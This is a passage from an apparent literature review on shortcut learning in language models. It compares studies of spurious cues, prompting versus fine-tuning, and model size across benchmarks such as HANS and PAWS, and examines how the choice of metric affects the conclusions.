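More recent experiments use decoder-only models, so they show what instruction data can teach but not what Flan-T5 has learned. For *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built training data in which grammar correlated with subject matter. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, and wrote all the facts of one kind in sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. The wording indicated only that two things were related, so it gave no clue to the subject. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples and tested them on completing the facts.

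The results below are for the instruction-tuned versions. In the "opposites" column, the sentence keeps its usual pattern, but words with opposite meanings replace the key words.

| Model size | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Usual pattern, opposites | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 84% |

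This is a shortcut, because accuracy falls by 41 to 54 points when a fact appears in another subject's sentence pattern but hardly changes when the usual pattern stays and its meaning changes. Larger models handle paraphrases better, but the 13-billion-parameter model loses the most accuracy when the pattern changes. The versions without instruction tuning gave similar results, so earlier instruction tuning did not protect the models from the shortcut.

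The correlation in this experiment was perfect, but real instruction data are more varied, so Shaib and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on tasks from the Flan collection, which was part of its training data. When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, the model classified tweet sentiment correctly 85% of the time with templates they counted as belonging to the task and 48% of the time with the others. For an NLI task, the figures were 61% and 46%.

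These drops are much weaker evidence. The researchers counted a template as belonging to the task if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. The other templates had already failed, so versions with synonyms would probably fail too. The results show that the model's answers depend on the template, but the link to a subject's sentence patterns is less certain.

### Tracing a shortcut to its training data

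In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) went further by changing the training data and checking whether the behaviour changed. They studied Tülu 3, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released all of its training data. The data combine many datasets, each for a different purpose, and a feature that is common in only one of them can become a cue. For example, about 85% of uses of "elucidate" come from a single coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a request unrelated to programming contains formal words like this.

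Another dataset teaches the model to reject false assumptions. It has about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", where the right response is that he didn't. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true statements in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

When the researchers trained models on fewer of these questions, or added similar questions about true inventions, the models rejected fewer true statements. This is good causal evidence that instruction data can teach a shortcut. The added questions work like the minority examples in MNLI.

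A template's style can also affect how a model reasons. Some of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks use headings such as "Context:" and ask for one-word answers. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions from BIG-bench into this style, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The change barely affected Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, so the new style had not made the questions much harder.

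Murray and colleagues found similar errors in commercial models from late 2025. For instance, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The training data for these models are not public, so the researchers could not trace the errors to a source.

The Flan collection is public, so the same method could determine whether the template containing "plausible" causes the model to answer the sports task with option numbers. Researchers could tune LM-adapted T5 on the collection twice, once unchanged and once with added yes-or-no tasks that also use the word. If only the first model gave option numbers, the template would be the cause.

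## Why do studies of decoder-only models disagree?

Some studies of decoder-only models report that prompted models are barely affected by spurious correlations, while others report that prompted models use shortcuts and that larger ones use them more. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they scored it. However, larger models probably do learn more from the examples in a prompt, and what they learn can include a misleading cue.

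### Prompted LLaMA and fine-tuned RoBERTa

*Mind the instructions* compares fine-tuning a model on a single task with giving it solved examples in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the base and large versions of RoBERTa. They prompted LLaMA, a decoder-only family from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca, its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were NLI, paraphrase detection and answering questions about a passage.

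For each task, the models learned from an ordinary dataset, such as MNLI or QQP. They then took tests on that dataset and on challenge sets such as HANS and PAWS. The researchers adjusted the scores for guessing and fitted a line through the origin for each type of model:

challenge-set score = β × ordinary score

A slope (β) of 1 means that the models do equally well on the ordinary and challenge sets, so they have not learned shortcuts from the ordinary data, while a slope of 0 means that their skill on the ordinary data does not help them on the challenge sets. The prompted models had slopes significantly closer to 1 than RoBERTa on all three tasks, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA.

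A slope below 1 could also mean that the challenge sets are harder. To rule this out, the researchers tested the models only on challenge sets and varied the data the models learned from. RoBERTa did much worse after learning from ordinary data than after learning from challenge-set data. The choice of data made little difference for the prompted models, and nearly all their slopes moved closer to 1.

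This is good evidence that a few ordinary examples in a prompt don't teach the shortcuts that fine-tuning teaches. One likely reason is that so few examples can hardly contain the correlation. McCoy and colleagues found that only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. A prompt with five random MNLI examples would have about a 3% chance of including such a pair.

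But the slope can't reveal a shortcut that a model already had. In the second comparison, a model that ignored the examples in its prompt would have a slope of 1, even if it answered "entailment" whenever two sentences shared their words. The slope can also make a weak model look good. Suppose a fine-tuned model has adjusted scores of 0.80 on ordinary data and 0.40 on a challenge set, and a prompted model has 0.20 and 0.18. The ratio is 0.5 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, yet the fine-tuned model does more than twice as well on the challenge set. LLaMA and Alpaca were in fact weaker overall than RoBERTa.

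### Larger models that did worse

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested eight prompted models on HANS and on altered versions of MNLI. The alterations included adding a true but irrelevant negated statement, such as "and green is not red", and rewriting the premise in biblical English. They concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

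Their main evidence comes from LLaMA2-Chat, a family of decoder-only models tuned for conversation. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and, for each part of HANS, the heuristic gap in points, with the mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples in brackets. The solved examples in the prompt came from MNLI.

| Prompt | Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
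| No solved examples | 7B | 42.1% | 37 (58%) | 26 (60%) | 35 (43%) |
| | 13B | 54.3% | 57 (71%) | 94 (53%) | 95 (48%) |
| | 70B | 57.7% | 26 (54%) | 8 (58%) | 43 (56%) |
| Three solved examples | 7B | 40.2% | −9 (71%) | −6 (56%) | 23 (45%) |
| | 13B | 59.1% | 49 (73%) | 75 (50%) | 80 (52%) |
| | 70B | 57.8% | 96 (52%) | 97 (51%) | 98 (51%) |

With three solved examples, the gap grows sharply with size on every part of HANS, and the 70B model gets almost every conflicting example wrong. Without them, the gap shows no steady trend with size. The 13B model has the largest gap on every part, and the 70B model has a smaller gap than the 7B model on two of the three.

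The 7B model got only about 40% of MNLI right, when guessing would get 33%, so its small gaps are not a sign of robustness. The 70B model got 58% right, so it can't have been answering "entailment" to everything. But it may have favoured that label, which would widen its gap whether or not it relied on shared words. Yuan and colleagues found that the 13B model, when given no solved examples, overused "entailment" even on ordinary MNLI pairs.

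Other models in the study don't fit a simple rule about size. When the newer LLaMA3 models were given no solved examples, the 70B model beat the 8B model on conflicting overlap examples (96.8% against 89.2%) but did far worse on conflicting constituent examples (11.1% against 40.1%). GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, had almost no gap on the overlap part when given three solved examples.

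Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put a cue in the prompt itself. Each prompt had four solved examples, and every example with one of the two labels ended with the cue, which was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test texts with the other label. A model that had learned to associate the cue with the first label would mislabel these texts.

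They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a decoder-only family from Meta. The figures below are simple averages over four datasets of film reviews, product reviews and social media posts.

| OPT size | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
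| 13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The cues clearly misled every size of OPT. Adding them only to the prompt or only to the test texts made little difference, so the drops came from the link between the two. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is much weaker. With the word cue, the drop grows with model size almost entirely because of the 13B model, and with the sentence cue, it barely changes.

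Tang and colleagues also cite GPT-2, where the word caused an average drop of 1.0 point for the base model and 33.7 for the large one. But GPT-2-base was already guessing on the unaltered texts, so we can learn little from this comparison. They also report that larger models had larger drops in information extraction, where the model had to copy out a detail such as a film director's name. But in their OPT results, the 13B model had a smaller drop than the 1.3B model in all four tests.

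### Does fine-tuning change the effect of size?

*Mind the instructions* mainly compares prompting with fine-tuning, whereas Yuan et al. and Tang et al. compare prompted models of different sizes, so their findings can all be true. Prompted models could be less affected by ordinary examples than a fine-tuned RoBERTa, while larger prompted models are more affected than smaller ones.

Prompting doesn't seem to be the reason that larger models sometimes do worse, because size doesn't consistently help after fine-tuning either. Zhou and colleagues found this in experiments where they planted the word "honestly" and six other types of cue in training data. The other cues included mentions of countries or cities, formal or casual wording, and imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In a dataset of beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth, the cue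 was a comment on its smell.

One study fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 12 combinations of dataset and cue, then reversed the correlation between cue and label and measured the drop in F1. The larger model's F1 fell more in eight cases, less in three and about the same in one. Its average drop was 16 points, compared with 11 for the smaller model, but most of that difference comes from the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews, where the 13B model's F1 fell by 56 points and the 7B model's by 4.

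The 13B model had apparently not learned the Yelp task well, so its results aren't convincing evidence that size does harm. It scored below BERT, a far smaller model, on the normal test for four of the five cues. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, resisted some cues better than the 7B model and others worse. On average, all three Llama models' scores dropped much less than BERT's, which suggests some benefit from size or better pretraining.

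*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* covers a wider range of sizes, with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers, with two kinds of preference tuning (DPO and KTO), in which it learns to favour good answers over bad ones. In one experiment, the models were trained to answer questions about a passage. In either 10% or 90% of the training data, the answer marked as correct was always "no answer". The table shows accuracy on a broader set of questions as that share rises.

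| Training method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
| KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |
| DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |

The 70B model lost the most accuracy with supervised fine-tuning, but it lost much less than the 8B model with either kind of preference tuning. In many of the other experiments, the larger share of misleading data did little harm to models of any size. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. Every model was already instruction-tuned, so the study can't show how instruction tuning affects shortcut reliance.

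Size therefore has inconsistent effects after fine-tuning too, and the choice between fine-tuning and prompting can't explain the whole conflict.

### Where the model learned the cue

The difference between natural and planted cues doesn't explain the conflict either. *Mind the instructions* and Yuan and colleagues both used HANS and PAWS, which test natural cues, but came to different conclusions. A more useful distinction is whether the model learned the cue during training or from the prompt.

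LLaMA2-Chat must have brought most of its overlap heuristic with it, since it had large gaps on HANS even without solved examples. Ordinary examples can still make such a gap wider. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with three kinds of prompt, with these results on the overlap part of HANS:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 83.8% |
| Three from MNLI | 93.3% | 38.7% |
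| Examples from the challenge sets | 86.3% | 90.3% |

This seems to contradict the finding that the choice of examples hardly matters. Three MNLI examples probably didn't teach GPT-3.5-Turbo anything about shared words, but they could have made it answer "entailment" more often. *Mind the instructions* guarded against this by balancing the labels in each prompt and drawing new examples for every question, while Yuan and colleagues chose three examples at random.

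A related experiment in *Mind the instructions* suggests how this could produce a trend with size. When all the examples in a prompt had the same label, accuracy fell reliably for the large models. The same study also tested 1,536 combinations of model and prompt on ANLI. Accuracy varied by up to 40 points depending on the set-up, and the wording of the final question mattered most. A size trend that appears with only one kind of prompt, like the one in LLaMA2-Chat, could therefore come from the prompt as much as from the models.

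Larger models are better at learning a cue that appears only in the prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 solved examples per label and swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%.

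When the labels in the prompt's examples were swapped, small models mostly ignored the change, while large ones often followed it. With every label swapped, accuracy measured against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and to as low as 31% for Google's PaLM. In another test, the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", so a model had to work out from the examples what each label meant. Larger models were better at this too. On RTE, PaLM was close to chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

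Wei and colleagues did not test shortcuts, and following swapped labels is a reasonable response to the prompt. But the ability to do so would also help a model learn that "This is a shortcut." goes with positive reviews. This could explain why the planted word misled OPT-13B more than the smaller OPT models. A larger model will not necessarily learn every cue, however. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, and found that the models clearly relied more on some features than on others.

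### How often the data contradict the cue

In Tang and colleagues' prompts, the cue always appeared with the same label, so a model had no evidence against the cue except its own understanding of the text. MNLI, by contrast, contains a few hundred exceptions to the overlap rule, and larger encoder-only models seem to learn more from such exceptions during fine-tuning. If larger models learn quickly from examples, they would be more robust when the data include exceptions and more vulnerable when they don't.

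Some other results fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues weakened the correlation between cue and label, the drops generally shrank for both the Llama models and BERT. When Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on data in which sentence patterns predicted the subject perfectly, the largest model lost the most accuracy once the patterns changed.

However, none of these experiments varies the number of exceptions in a prompt across several model sizes. Tang and colleagues came closest when they varied how many of eight solved examples contained the cue. Putting the cue in one example caused a larger drop in performance than putting it in four. This shows that a model can learn a cue from very little evidence, but because they never put the cue in an example with the other label, they didn't test how much evidence a model needs to reject it.

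### How the measure changes the ranking

Measuring shortcut reliance by the drop in accuracy tends to make accurate models look worse, because they have more accuracy to lose. Subtracting the drops in Tang and colleagues' results from the accuracy on unaltered texts gives the accuracy on altered texts, which suggests a different conclusion about OPT.

| OPT size | Accuracy with the misleading word | Accuracy with the misleading sentence |
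|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7B | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7B | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13B | 71.1% | 57.1% |

With the sentence, the 13B model has the largest drop but is still more accurate than the 1.3B model, so it looks more vulnerable only when judged by the drop. With the word, the 13B model has both the largest drop and the lowest accuracy, so the scoring alone can't explain its result.

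The same problem arises in Yuan and colleagues' results for paraphrases. From QQP to PAWS, accuracy falls from 61.6% to 49.5% for the 7B version of LLaMA2-Chat and from 71.7% to 52.0% for the 70B version. The smaller model has the smaller drop (12 points against 20) and keeps a larger share of its QQP accuracy (80% against 73%). But the larger model is still slightly more accurate on PAWS, and it keeps the larger share if the scores are adjusted for guessing, because the smaller model is just below chance on PAWS and the larger one is just above it.

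The choice of measure therefore explains a good part of the supposed harm from size. It can't explain why, with three solved examples, LLaMA2-Chat's accuracy on conflicting overlap examples fell from 75.3% for the 7B model to 3.6% for the 70B model. That drop might reflect a bias toward answering "entailment" regardless of word overlap, which could be tested by comparing the models on non-entailment pairs with few shared words.

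### Evidence from attention

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, examined the models' attention instead of scoring their answers. They measured how well three simple patterns predicted the attention in LLaMA and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. In these patterns, each word attends to the first word of the sentence, to the previous word or to itself. A model that relies heavily on these patterns makes little use of a sentence's content.

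Attention followed these simple patterns less closely in larger models, especially in the deeper layers. Instruction tuning made attention follow them more closely, but the effect was smaller and the researchers tested it only at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also compared the models' attention with the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. Non-native English speakers' eye movements followed the patterns more closely than native speakers' did, which somewhat supports the idea that the patterns reflect weaker comprehension.

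This is at most indirect evidence that size reduces reliance on shortcuts and instruction tuning increases it. Attention weights show which words a model draws on but not how it uses them, and the models in this experiment were reading single sentences with no labels to predict. The lexical-overlap heuristic would not appear among these patterns, since using it requires comparing words across two sentences. The result is also compatible with Alpaca's slight edge in *Mind the instructions*, because a model can attend more to the previous word and still resist a misleading cue.

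### What carries over to encoder-decoder models?

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, Elamparithy M and colleagues, 2025) compared all three designs on logical deduction. Each item gives some facts ("Batman is kind") and rules (anyone kind and generous is helpful), and asks whether a statement follows. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 40,000 items that needed up to seven steps of reasoning, then tested them on items that needed up to 11. A second test replaced the descriptive words with random strings, so that "kind" might become "a#d}", which kept the logic intact but removed any help from the words' meanings.

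The table also gives AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | Design | Accuracy, words → strings | AUROC, words → strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder-only | 71% → 61% | 0.76 → 0.60 |
| BART-Base | Encoder-decoder | 74% → 55% | 0.62 → 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-Base | Encoder-decoder | 76% → 54% | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | 73% → 53% | 0.50 → 0.60 |

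Roy and colleagues conclude that models with an encoder generalise more robustly than all but very large decoder-only models. Their results support this for BERT but not for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 had the highest accuracy with ordinary words, but its accuracy fell 22 points with random strings, slightly more than Qwen's. Qwen also had a higher AUROC than Flan-T5 with random strings. GPT-5, which the researchers only prompted, got every item right in both tests, so a decoder-only design doesn't prevent a model from doing this task.

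Flan-T5's drop suggests that it relied on familiar words, but the strings also break into tokens that rarely appeared together in the models' training data. The test may measure difficulty with unusual text as well as reliance on a shortcut. Roy and colleagues tested only one size of Flan-T5 and reported no results for T5, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture, size and instruction tuning.

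Some findings on decoder-only models depend on how those models process a prompt. Tang and colleagues found that a cue hurt performance most when it came at the end of an example. T5's encoder processes the whole prompt in both directions, so the position of a cue might matter less, but that needs testing. The problems with drops, slopes and label preferences would affect a comparison of T5 models just as much.

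The decoder-only model most relevant to Flan-T5 is Flan-PaLM, which Hyung Won Chung and colleagues made alongside it in 2022. When Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the prompt, Flan-PaLM followed the swapped labels less than PaLM did, and its accuracy never fell below chance. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM learned the mapping better than PaLM, scoring 9.6 points higher at 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model rely more on the usual meanings of labels and also become better at learning new ones.

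If Flan-T5 behaves the same way, it should resist a planted cue when the labels are familiar words such as "positive" and "negative", but learn the cue more readily than its base checkpoint when the labels are arbitrary. Running Tang and colleagues' experiment on Flan-T5 with both kinds of label would test this.
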